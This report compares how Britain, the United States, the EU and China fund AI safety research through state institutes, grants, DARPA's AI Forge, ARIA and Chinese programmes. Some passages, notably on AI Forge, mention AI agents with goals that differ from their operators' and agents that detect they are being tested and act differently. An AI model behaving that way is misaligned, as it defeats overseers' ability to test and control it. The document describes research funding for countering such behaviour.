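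The clearest figure for research comes from a 2025 tender, in which the Commission offered €9.08 million for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Contractors were to work out how each kind of harm might happen and build tests for it.

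The Commission wanted these tests to enforce the law, but if it releases a good test for loss of control, other researchers can use it too. Even if the Commission spent the whole sum in one year, it would spend only about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. The EU also pays for AI safety research through grants to universities and companies, but the AI Office doesn't carry out that research itself.

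The EU's AI Office gets its money from the EU budget, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt each year within a seven-year plan. The Commission created the office by its own decision and could reorganise it in the same way. But the AI Act gives the Commission duties, such as supervising the most capable models, that would remain even if the office closed. Only the Parliament and the member states, acting together, can change the law to remove those duties. The EU's testing work therefore has a firmer legal basis than AISI's or CAISI's, although the law doesn't say how much the Commission must spend on it.

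France also has a national institute, INESIA, which it announced in January 2025. INESIA connects four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business run the institute together.

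INESIA depends on the staff and budgets of its four members, because France did not create a new legal body for it. Counting those budgets in full as AI safety spending would greatly overstate what France spends. The arrangement helps INESIA last, since no single budget line pays for the whole institute. But each member has other work and can move its staff back to it without anyone formally cutting INESIA.

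### Borrowing the models

AISI and CAISI test models that companies choose to lend them. These loans are in-kind support, which means that a funder gives computing credits, model access or staff time instead of money. An AI company may strongly influence what a state institute can study without paying anything into its budget.

The Associated Press report compares AI testing with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. A car regulator can buy the same car as any other customer, and an AI institute can pay to use a model that is already on sale. To find problems before release, however, the institute needs the unreleased version, which only the company can provide. It may also depend on the company for a copy without the usual safeguards, or for information about how the company trained the model.

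AISI describes its access as a strength. It tests leading models before release, has what it calls privileged access to companies' development methods, and helps companies with their safety decisions. It also recently expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. In return, companies get expert testing at public expense, including by people who know about weapons and cyberattacks. That gives them a reason to continue the arrangement, which has produced tests that would otherwise be impossible.

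A company can decide which version of a model to provide, how much time to allow for testing and what background information to share, and it can withdraw access altogether. Researchers who depend on future access have a reason to avoid a dispute over the last model they tested, even if nobody has threatened them. This is a plausible route to capture, though there is little direct evidence that it has happened at AISI. Outsiders would struggle to recognise a softened report because they have no access to the same model and can't repeat the test.

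In the United States, companies' cooperation has been voluntary under both Biden and Trump. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. In September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the American centre assesses, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want competent testing, prefer a friendly tester to a regulator with powers, or both.

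The institutes don't need a company's permission to test open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. AISI recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two of the leading open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI can test many Chinese models in the same way, which makes them convenient to study as well as politically attractive. Neither institute can learn much about the most capable closed models this way.

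Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a model's developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's software interface or other technical means, and to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

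These powers have limits that matter for research. The Commission can evaluate a model only for one of the two legal reasons, not simply out of scientific interest. Its staff must also protect trade secrets, so they can't publish everything they find. And the law largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use may be able to keep it away from the Commission. AISI can get access earlier, but only if the developer agrees.

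Burnham has suggested going further than voluntary loans. One of the four principles the Prime Minister put to MPs in November was independent verification by experts, who might work inside the AI companies. Working there would give them a closer view of unreleased models than a short test does. The principles are a starting point for negotiations among the G20 countries, and British law doesn't yet require any company to accept such experts.

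### Safety research or national advantage

The economic case for state institutes is strong. Unlike a company, a state institute loses no sales when a test delays a product. It can also publish its methods, as AISI has done with Inspect, free model-testing software that other researchers use and build on. A fall in AI companies' share prices might reduce a donor's giving, but it doesn't directly reduce the budget of an institute funded by taxes.

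Governments also have secret knowledge that universities and charities lack, including some about what real attackers find difficult. This knowledge makes it easier to judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so AISI's tests are good partly because of its connections with the security services.

Critics of state institutes think this closeness leads the institutes to put national security and competitiveness first. In the American case there is direct evidence, since NIST names market dominance as a purpose of the 2027 increase. The White House's wider work on AI suggests similar priorities. A letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* is addressed to the Director of National Intelligence as chair of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence.

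British ministers have made similar arguments in milder terms. A written statement on AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology mentions defending democracy, but also keeping the democratic world's lead in AI and being first to benefit from the wealth it creates. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain has some reason to avoid conflict with them.

How much the payer's motive matters depends on the topic. A test that shows a model can help to make a pathogen is useful to every country, whether the government that paid for it cares about humanity or only about its own citizens. National security budgets will probably keep funding such tests. They are a less reliable source of money for theory about systems that don't yet exist, or for studies of how AI affects ordinary users. A government may also have reasons not to publish results, for instance when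 a test reveals a weakness in an American model that a rival government could exploit, or when a bad result would hurt a company it wants to promote.

People disagree about whether to keep such institutes at a distance from political leaders. Some people interviewed by the Associated Press feared that White House officials might alter or suppress the American centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others thought that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. AISI's experience gives some support to this second view, since it appears to have moved closer to the Prime Minister in the year it received its extra £120 million. Unlike the American centre, however, AISI has continued to publish its research.

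NIST has told Congress that, with the 2027 increase, it expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models that year, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Without the increase, it expects to publish four in 2027.

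## Public research grants in the United States, Britain and the European Union

A public research grant pays researchers at other institutions, usually universities, while a state institute hires its own. Like state institutes, universities lose no sales when a study finds a flaw in a model, so grants are an obvious way to pay for safety research that companies won't fund. How well grants work depends partly on rules that have little to do with AI, such as how long an award lasts, and partly on how officials define the topic before anyone applies.

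### From call to payment

A funding agency publishes a call for proposals, which sets the topic, the budget, the deadline and who may apply. Researchers write proposals and their universities endorse them. The agency asks outside experts to score the proposals, a process called peer review, and usually funds proposals in order of rank until the money runs out. It then signs a contract that fixes the length of the award and the reports the researchers must write.

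A university that receives a research grant keeps part of it for overheads, such as buildings and administrators. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, adds a flat 25% to most direct costs, so about a fifth of a grant goes on overheads. American universities negotiate their own rates with the government, and large ones often charge more than 50%, which takes at least a third of the grant. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of Britain's research councils, normally pays 80% of a project's full cost and leaves the university to find the rest.

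Safety research can be at a disadvantage at each step of the grant process. If no call for proposals mentions safety, a proposal on how to detect deception by AI systems competes with proposals from all of computer science, and reviewers may find it too speculative. If awards last only a year, a university can't promise a doctoral student a salary throughout a degree. If the process takes a year, the models researchers planned to study may be out of date when the money arrives. With a call devoted to safety, such proposals don't have to compete with the rest of computer science, but officials get to decide what counts as safety.

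### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computer science at American universities. Its $20 million programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, was devoted to safety and had proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF called for research on systems that withstand extreme events and on ways to monitor systems for unsafe behaviour.

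In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million for work on autonomous machines and generative AI. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, counted 11 winning projects, so the average award was just under $1 million. One project studied reinforcement learning guided by a formal specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do.

NSF has since archived the programme, and its successors are narrower. One, a $250,000 *EAGER* award to the National Academy of Sciences, ran from September 2025 to August 2026 and paid for a research agenda on securing AI. The agenda may guide later grants, but the award didn't fund the research itself. The larger successor is AI Forge, a national security programme that NSF runs with the military.

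Safety was a small part of NSF's AI work even while the programme was open. NSF reports investing more than $700 million a year in AI on its page *Super Intelligence*, which it renamed after a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use that term. The programme's two rounds totalled $20 million, or about $10 million a year, which is 1.4% of $700 million. This percentage leaves out any safety work funded through NSF's general computer science competitions.

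### What the budget fights mean for a five-year project

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) budget from about $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion. The Senate's bill gave the agency $9.0 billion and the House's gave it $7.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. A stopgap law in November 2025 kept NSF funding at its 2025 level until the end of January. Congress then settled on $8.75 billion, according to *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, a summary by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

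The administration again proposed cutting the NSF's budget for 2027. *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, gives the request as $3.96 billion, about 55% below the 2026 budget. According to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), the committee approved $7 billion instead, in a 32–28 vote on 13 May. That would be a 20% cut. The committee also proposed $7 billion the year before, but the final budget was $1.75 billion higher, so its vote is a poor guide to the result.

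The Association of American Medical Colleges calculated that the House bill would cut NSF's main research account by 10.3%, to $6.4 billion. The bill would also move NSF's science education programmes into that account. If the account has to cover their costs, existing research would lose more than 10.3%.

The type of grant determines whether a budget cut affects a project that is already running. NSF commits all the money for a standard grant at the start, as it did for the National Academy's $250,000, so a five-year project can continue through several years of cuts. It commits the money for a continuing grant in yearly instalments, each of which depends on Congress voting enough money that year.

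Most of a cut to a research agency's budget falls on new projects. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and has already promised $40 million of it to running projects, leaving $60 million for new ones. A 20% budget cut would reduce the money for new projects by a third, to $40 million. A 55% cut would leave only $5 million, so the agency would turn away almost all of that year's applicants. A team whose five-year grant ended that year would probably have to break up, however good its work was.

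Proposed cuts can do damage even if Congress rejects them. The administration proposed its 2026 budget in the spring of 2025, and Congress didn't settle NSF's funding until the following January, four months into the fiscal year. Meanwhile, universities had to decide how many doctoral students to admit without knowing whether NSF would have $3.9 billion or $9 billion. Topics with few other funders, such as theory about future systems, probably suffer most, because a department that doubts it will get a grant can hire in a more commercial field.

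In 2026 the administration also removed the members of the National Science Board, the outside scientists and engineers who set NSF's policies. The White House said a 2021 Supreme Court decision made the firing necessary, according to the American Institute of Physics's budget tracker, *FY2027 National Science Foundation* (2026). FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that the House bill nevertheless raises the board's budget by $50,000. Peer reviewers still score individual proposals, but the board influenced the agency's priorities, which determine whether NSF calls for proposals on AI safety.

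### AI Forge and its military sponsor

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on three safety topics: interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), AI control (keeping a system within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Under the plan, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, would lead the work with NSF and CAISI.

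DARPA's research agenda for its AI Forge programme, *AI Forge* (2026), justifies the programme with a military version of Arrow's argument. According to the agenda, certain problems are underfunded because companies neglect work that lacks "immediate commercial payoff". Its examples are systems that make life-or-death decisions or act faster than people can supervise.

Much of the agenda is clearly safety research. One challenge is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is to contain an AI agent on the assumption that it is untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operators'. The agenda also covers tests that still work when an agent detects that it is being tested. A university could publish useful results on any of these topics without mentioning the armed forces.

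The companies that build the most advanced models helped choose these topics. Eight of them agreed on the challenges with AI chiefs from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies at a workshop in January 2026. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA offers companies the chance to "expand national security credibility" and to use university talent on problems that none of them treats as a competitive advantage. If the programme works, companies may start paying for research on these topics themselves, which is one of its stated aims. But the list may leave out questions that would embarrass all eight companies.

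Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge, according to the questions and answers in *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. If a university sends several, the organisers read only the first that meets the rules. A university with ten good safety groups therefore has to choose among them before any outside expert sees their ideas.

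A governing council chooses teams based on their abstracts to present their plans at a "Pitch Day". The council then selects the winners, and Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, negotiates a contract with each university. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Permanent residents and all other foreign participants need approval before the pitch. This requirement is an obstacle for American AI departments, where many doctoral students come from abroad.

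Projects in DARPA's AI Forge program last 12 months. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a listing of the official notice, gave an expected range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, but the first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, including overheads. At a university that adds 50% for overheads, a $1.5 million award would leave $1 million for the research. Projects also receive cloud credits for computing and access to models, which could be worth a lot to a university team.

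The short awards suit engineering better than theory. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, and universities can apply again in later cycles. A five-year project would have to win its first award and then four renewals. Even with a two-in-three chance at each renewal, fewer than one in five teams would win all four.

The terms for publication are better, because the work must count as fundamental research, which in American policy means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Software should carry a permissive open-source licence, so other researchers and companies can use it for free. The results should therefore be a public good, even though a defence agency pays for them. There were no results yet in August 2026, when the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

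### ARIA and the programme director's discretion

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives one person much more say over a research programme than a research council would. It appoints programme directors, who each build a programme around an idea and may change its direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. That averages about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of AISI's annual budget.

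David Dalrymple, the first director, wanted to use mathematical proof to make powerful AI safe. A "gatekeeper" would check an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of its surroundings and allow only those that met a safety specification. ARIA divided the programme into three areas: building tools for writing such models and proofs, training AI systems to use them, and testing the result in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials.

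ARIA set aside £18 million for the training work and planned to give all of it to one non-profit organisation. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. After Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that the competition would probably end with no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and the chief executive soon agreed.

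ARIA had a good reason to withdraw the £18 million, since Dalrymple had concluded that companies would soon do the work anyway. A research council that had promised the money might have spent it regardless. But ARIA's freedom to change course also makes its funding less reliable. A few senior people cancelled the programme's largest planned award within a couple of conversations, and the teams had no warning.

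ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for trials in physical systems, although it let the existing projects finish. One is a start-up's study of pharmaceutical supply chains, for which the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA did not change its contracts with the teams that build the tools, so researchers with signed contracts were much more secure than those relying on its published plans.

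A revised plan in May 2026 moved the £18 million to the tools. Ammann's second reason for the change, given in *Safeguarded AI*, was that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, and on cybersecurity in particular. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, has a long history with this approach and previously led HACMS, a DARPA programme which showed that formally verified software could resist attack.

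The programme has moved closer to work that companies have their own reasons to fund. The original plan was meant to limit what a powerful AI system could do. The new one mostly uses AI to make other software more secure. This is useful safety research too, but customers are more likely to pay for it. Ammann looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the tools to train their next models, which might make those models more capable as well as easier to check. The tools will still be a public good because they will be open source.

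ARIA has kept its later commitments short. Its latest call offers funding for teams that work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. It may pause or close the call, or make no awards in a given quarter.

### AISI's small grants and UKRI's part in them

AISI pays for some outside research through two schemes of its own. The older, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports research on how AI could disrupt systems society depends on, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the fund at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase.

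UK Research and Innovation mostly handled the review of applications. Two of its bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the review with more than 150 external reviewers, which made the choice of projects somewhat independent of the AI Security Institute. The institute received over 300 applications and funded 20, a success rate of less than 7%.

Each grant was worth up to £200,000, and the winners had 12 months to spend it, according to the official notice, AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*. That is enough to employ perhaps one or two researchers for a year. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) described the projects as exploratory and said the winners could apply for a planned second phase. The first phase makes sense as a cheap way to find promising ideas, but only if money for the next step arrives before the researchers take other jobs.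 AISI's *Grants* page lists the 20 projects and says applications are closed, but gives no dates for a second phase.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, so the budget would fund between 25 and 100 projects. AISI hasn't published the number of awards on its grants page.

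Under this scheme, a team could have a decision in about ten weeks, while the models it wants to study are still current. AISI aims to answer a first expression of interest within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks on a full proposal, and AISI decides within another four. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant, which is close to asking for work that no company would pay for.

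The process is fast, but it makes applicants somewhat less independent. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" from its own staff, who helps to rewrite the proposal before AISI judges it. Applicants get expert advice, but they also learn what AISI would prefer them to say. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their progress. A small charity may struggle to pay salaries while it waits, though a university can manage, so AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

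Together the two schemes come to £13.5 million, about a fifth of AISI's annual budget. Britain's larger grants for alignment research go through the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that has awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. UKRI also supports Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a network whose wider remit includes fairness and practical uses of AI in hospitals and schools. In January 2026 the network divided close to £200,000 among 11 projects, or about £18,000 each, which pays for meetings and a few months of someone's time (RAI UK, 2026).

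### One European call, step by step

The EU's Horizon Europe programme offers larger grants over longer periods, but applicants wait much longer for them. One example is a 2025 call on how to test general-purpose AI, described in *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page by Ideal-ist, a network of advisers who help people apply for EU money.

The European Commission offered €7 million for two projects, at €3–4 million each. It wanted new ways to forecast what abilities a model would gain, tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and methods that explain how new abilities arise. It also expected the research to help the AI Office, the EU's regulator, enforce the AI Act.

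Applicants for this kind of grant must form a consortium of at least three organisations from three countries, at least one of them in the EU. In this case the Commission also required each organisation to be in an EU country or in Iceland, Norway, Canada, Israel, South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If a company or institution from elsewhere controlled a partner, the Commission and the partner's government both had to approve a guarantee that the EU's strategic interests were safe. These rules excluded American and Chinese universities, and with them many of the people who know most about testing advanced models.

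The proposals had to cover a lot besides research. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, the EU's official record of the call, lists requirements to involve social scientists, measure progress against numerical targets, share results on a European platform and set aside work for an industry partnership on AI and robotics. Results were open access by default. Projects also had to move from level 2 to level 5 on a nine-point scale of how ready a technology is for use, which someone with an idea for a working test could do far more easily than someone who wanted to prove a theorem.

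The Commission published the call on 6 May 2025 and closed it on 2 October. Reviewers met in November. The Commission then had until 2 March 2026 to announce the results and until 2 June to sign the contracts. It normally pays an advance soon after signing, so if it used all the time allowed, the winners would have received their first money about 13 months after the call was published. AI progress over a shorter period, 12 months, led Dalrymple to abandon an £18 million plan.

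Of the 28 proposals, 20 passed the quality threshold, and together they asked for €75 million. The two winners scored at least 14.5 out of 15. Seven proposals scored 14 or more, so at least one team missed out by half a point or less. With margins this small, the choice of reviewers can easily decide the result. Bidding is also expensive. If each consortium spent €50,000 of staff time on its proposal, the 28 proposals cost €1.4 million, a fifth of the money on offer.

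The topic's budget had already limited safety research here before peer review, and it was a bigger obstacle than the reviewers, as a comparison with the other topics in the same call shows.

| Topic | Budget, € million | Proposals reviewed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI across cloud and local computing | 30 | 73 | 4 |
| Better learning methods for general-purpose AI | 30 | 22 | 2 |
| Advanced sensors | 25 | 88 | 4 |
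| Soft robotics | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Software engineering for AI | 15 | 56 | 3 |
| Assessing general-purpose AI | 7 | 28 | 2 |
| Generative AI for Africa | 5 | 214 | 3 |

The European Commission set aside more than four times as much for making general-purpose AI learn better as for assessing its abilities and risks. Proposals in the two topics had similar success rates, at 9% and 7%. Assessment received about 5% of the call's €132 million, a share that officials had set when they drew up the programme, before researchers wrote their proposals.

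KnoWare is almost certainly one of the two winners, because its subject matches the topic and CORDIS lists it under the same call. Its researchers will look for early signs that a model is about to gain an ability, such as partial success at a task, and will use methods from psychological testing. The project runs from 2026 to 2029, according to *KnoWare* by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinates it. The 13 partners come from nine countries and include the University of Warwick in England and the University of Guelph in Canada.

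If KnoWare's grant is between €3 million and €4 million and lasts three years, each of its 13 partners gets an average of roughly €77,000 to €103,000 a year, enough for about one researcher. These small teams have to spend a good deal of time coordinating. But three years is long enough to train a doctoral student in many European countries, and the project could continue if one partner left.

### Trustworthy AI as industrial policy

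The European Commission's announcements involve much larger sums, but not all of the money is for safety research. In January 2026 the Commission opened a €221.8 million call for "trustworthy" AI services and innovative data services. Counting the whole call as safety funding would make the EU appear to spend several times as much as Britain.

The funding described in *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), includes money for robotics, quantum technologies, photonics (the use of light in devices such as sensors), virtual worlds, and support for the EU's strategy to get industry to adopt AI. More than €40 million, or 18%, is for open internet software meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers. None of these categories is safety research in itself, and most are plainly industrial policy.

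Some safety work will probably take place inside these projects. In April 2026 the French company Giskard, which tests AI systems, advertised for partners in a 2026 Horizon competition to speed up the use of generative AI in priority industries. In its notice, *Trustworthy GenAI Evaluation for GenAI4EU Booster* (2026), Giskard offered to check the partners' products for false statements, data leaks and weak safeguards. Companies already have a reason to buy this kind of testing, because customers want it.

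The EU doesn't publish how much of the call's budget goes to safety. If the share were 5%, as in the 2025 call, it would be about €12 million. That is only a guess, and the true share could be lower, since the published headings include no topic like the 2025 one on assessing general-purpose AI.

### Grants for topics that researchers choose

The European Research Council (ERC), also part of Horizon Europe, lets researchers propose projects on any topic, and panels of scientists judge them on scientific quality alone. Its standard grants run for up to five years and are worth up to €1.5 million, €2 million or €2.5 million, depending on career stage. The winner needs a host institution in the EU or an associated country, but no consortium, industry partner or plan to move up a technology readiness scale.

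These terms suit the kinds of safety research that have no buyer. A mathematician could spend five years on a theory of how AI systems might come to pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and a negative result would be respectable. No ministry or AI company helps choose the question. The researcher can also change direction when AI changes, as ARIA did, but doesn't need a programme director's permission.

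The European Research Council (ERC) reserves no money for safety research. A proposal on alignment competes with the best work in computer science or mathematics, and the panel may include nobody who knows the field. If safety proposals do badly one year, no official is responsible for making up the shortfall. ERC grants also pay for people more readily than for large amounts of computing, and they don't provide access to unreleased models. They are therefore better suited to theory and work on open-weight models than to testing the most advanced systems.

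British researchers can apply for ERC grants and the larger collaborative ones because Britain has been an associate member of Horizon Europe since 2024. A safety group at a British university could therefore still have a source of public money if the British government changed its policy. The arrangement covers only the current programme, which ends in 2027, and Britain would need a new agreement to join the next one.

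## How China pays for safety research

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a budget for "AI anquan" could pay for research on whether a model will obey its operators, for protecting a data centre from hackers, or for filters that block politically sensitive answers. Some translators use both English words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

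The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, says early Chinese policy focused more on security and sovereign control over AI than on its technical safety. It dates the first hint of official concern about the most advanced systems to September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control.

Company figures have the same problem. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a team that finds, generates and cleans training data. Counting its whole budget as safety spending would therefore include a lot of ordinary model-building.

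Babou and Wong, of the American Science and Technology Policy Institute, examined four ways the Chinese state funds AI research in general. They knew of no persuasive discussion of whether the usual comparisons with American spending were credible. There is no public total for spending on safety research, so the best evidence comes from the terms of individual grants and from what researchers publish.

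### Grants from the National Natural Science Foundation

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main funder of basic research at Chinese universities. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the NSFC's natural science budget for 2026 is 41.86 billion yuan (about $6 billion at seven yuan to the dollar), a significant increase. This budget covers every science, and the part that goes to AI safety is not public.

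One NSFC programme funds "explainable and generalisable" AI methods, but none of the 11 topics in its 2026 call for proposals is mainly about safety. The call, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), starts from the premise that deep learning is fragile and hard to explain. Its topics include fusion reactors, aerospace engines, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, and proteins that survive extreme heat. The closest to safety is a project on why neural networks memorise in some cases and reason in others, and why their training sometimes becomes unstable. Another project, on AI models of the physical world, includes some work on making safe decisions.

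Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, drew a similar conclusion from a recent NSFC call. *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) summarises her conclusion that the individual grants are modest but belong to a systematic effort to use AI throughout the sciences.

The smaller grants in the explainable AI programme are worth about 2 million yuan over three years, or roughly $95,000 a year. Each partner in KnoWare, the European project on testing general-purpose AI, gets a similar amount, but the Chinese grants probably pay for more work because salaries are lower. Applications closed on 20 March 2026, about nine months before projects start in January 2027.

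To apply, the lead researcher must have a senior professional title, and NSFC excludes postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone outside an institution registered with it. Under NSFC's general application rules (*申请规定*), a researcher in China without a registered employer may apply for two other, basic types of grant if a registered institution agrees to act as host. An independent safety group would therefore need a university or institute to sponsor it.

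NSFC's information science department made a more promising offer in September 2026. Its notice, *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), asked for important ideas so disputed that normal peer review would probably reject them. The grants can last up to five years, with a chance of renewal, and don't count towards the usual limit on how many projects a researcher may hold. Theory about AI systems that don't yet exist would fit this description well, though NSFC has not reserved any of the money for safety.

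### The national AI programme and its matching rule

China also has a national "major programme" for AI, which gives researchers much more specific instructions. Its stated goal is for Chinese AI to lead the world and be used throughout the economy and in defence. The first open call for 2026, the programme office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, has six tasks, all in AI for science.

One of the six is a safety task. Teams must build tools that find invented citations, false facts and impossible experiments in the output of scientific AI systems. The tools must catch at least 90% of false citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%. Three teams will compete on the task in parallel. The call allows for up to 43 projects, so the safety task gets 7% of them.

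The teams must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan they receive from the central government. A team with a state grant of 5 million yuan would need at least another 20 million, perhaps from a company or a local government. A company might well pay for a tool that catches invented citations, because it makes a scientific AI system easier to sell. Funding to show that a popular alignment method cannot work would probably be harder to find. The matching rule favours research that can be sold, and the programme's only safety task addresses a fault that companies already want to fix.

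Project leaders also face limits that apply jointly to this programme and NSFC programmes, according to *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"*, a notice from NYU Shanghai to its researchers. A well-known professor therefore can't freely collect grants from both.

| 2026 call | State money per project | Length | Projects planned |
|---|---|---|---|
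| NSFC explainable AI, smaller grants | about 2 million yuan | 3 years | about 5 |
| NSFC explainable AI, larger grants | 3–5 million yuan | 3 years | about 4 |
| NSFC disputed ideas | usually 1–10 million yuan | up to 5 years, renewable | not stated |
| National AI programme | not stated | 2 years | up to 43, of which 3 on safety |

The national programme's call covers only its openly announced projects. The office may fund other safety work that the public can't see.

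### State-backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

A laboratory with its own core budget can start a safety project without first winning a grant. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important Chinese example. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, counted papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) in its 2026 report. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of them, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

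*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes the laboratory as a government-backed institution that exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and helped create SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests whose topics include chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

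In 2025 its researchers worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into realistic computer networks. The seven models they tested managed some simple break-ins, but none got past working defences such as web application firewalls. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test is probably more useful now than the result.

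Beijing has at least two comparable bodies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a government-backed research centre that also evaluates models. The newer Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, works much like a state institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models.

No public figures show how much of these laboratories' budgets goes to safety, or how the cities and the central government share the cost. If a laboratory's leaders moved its safety researchers to another topic, outsiders might notice only when it stopped publishing safety papers.

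### CnAISDA, an association of existing institutions

In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's national AI safety institute. No single group won. In February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the Chinese counterpart to Britain's AISI and its American equivalent.

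*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of CnAISDA and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed centres such as the Beijing Academy, and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Each member keeps its own identity and staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and in mid-2025 it had no formal secretariat.

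CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

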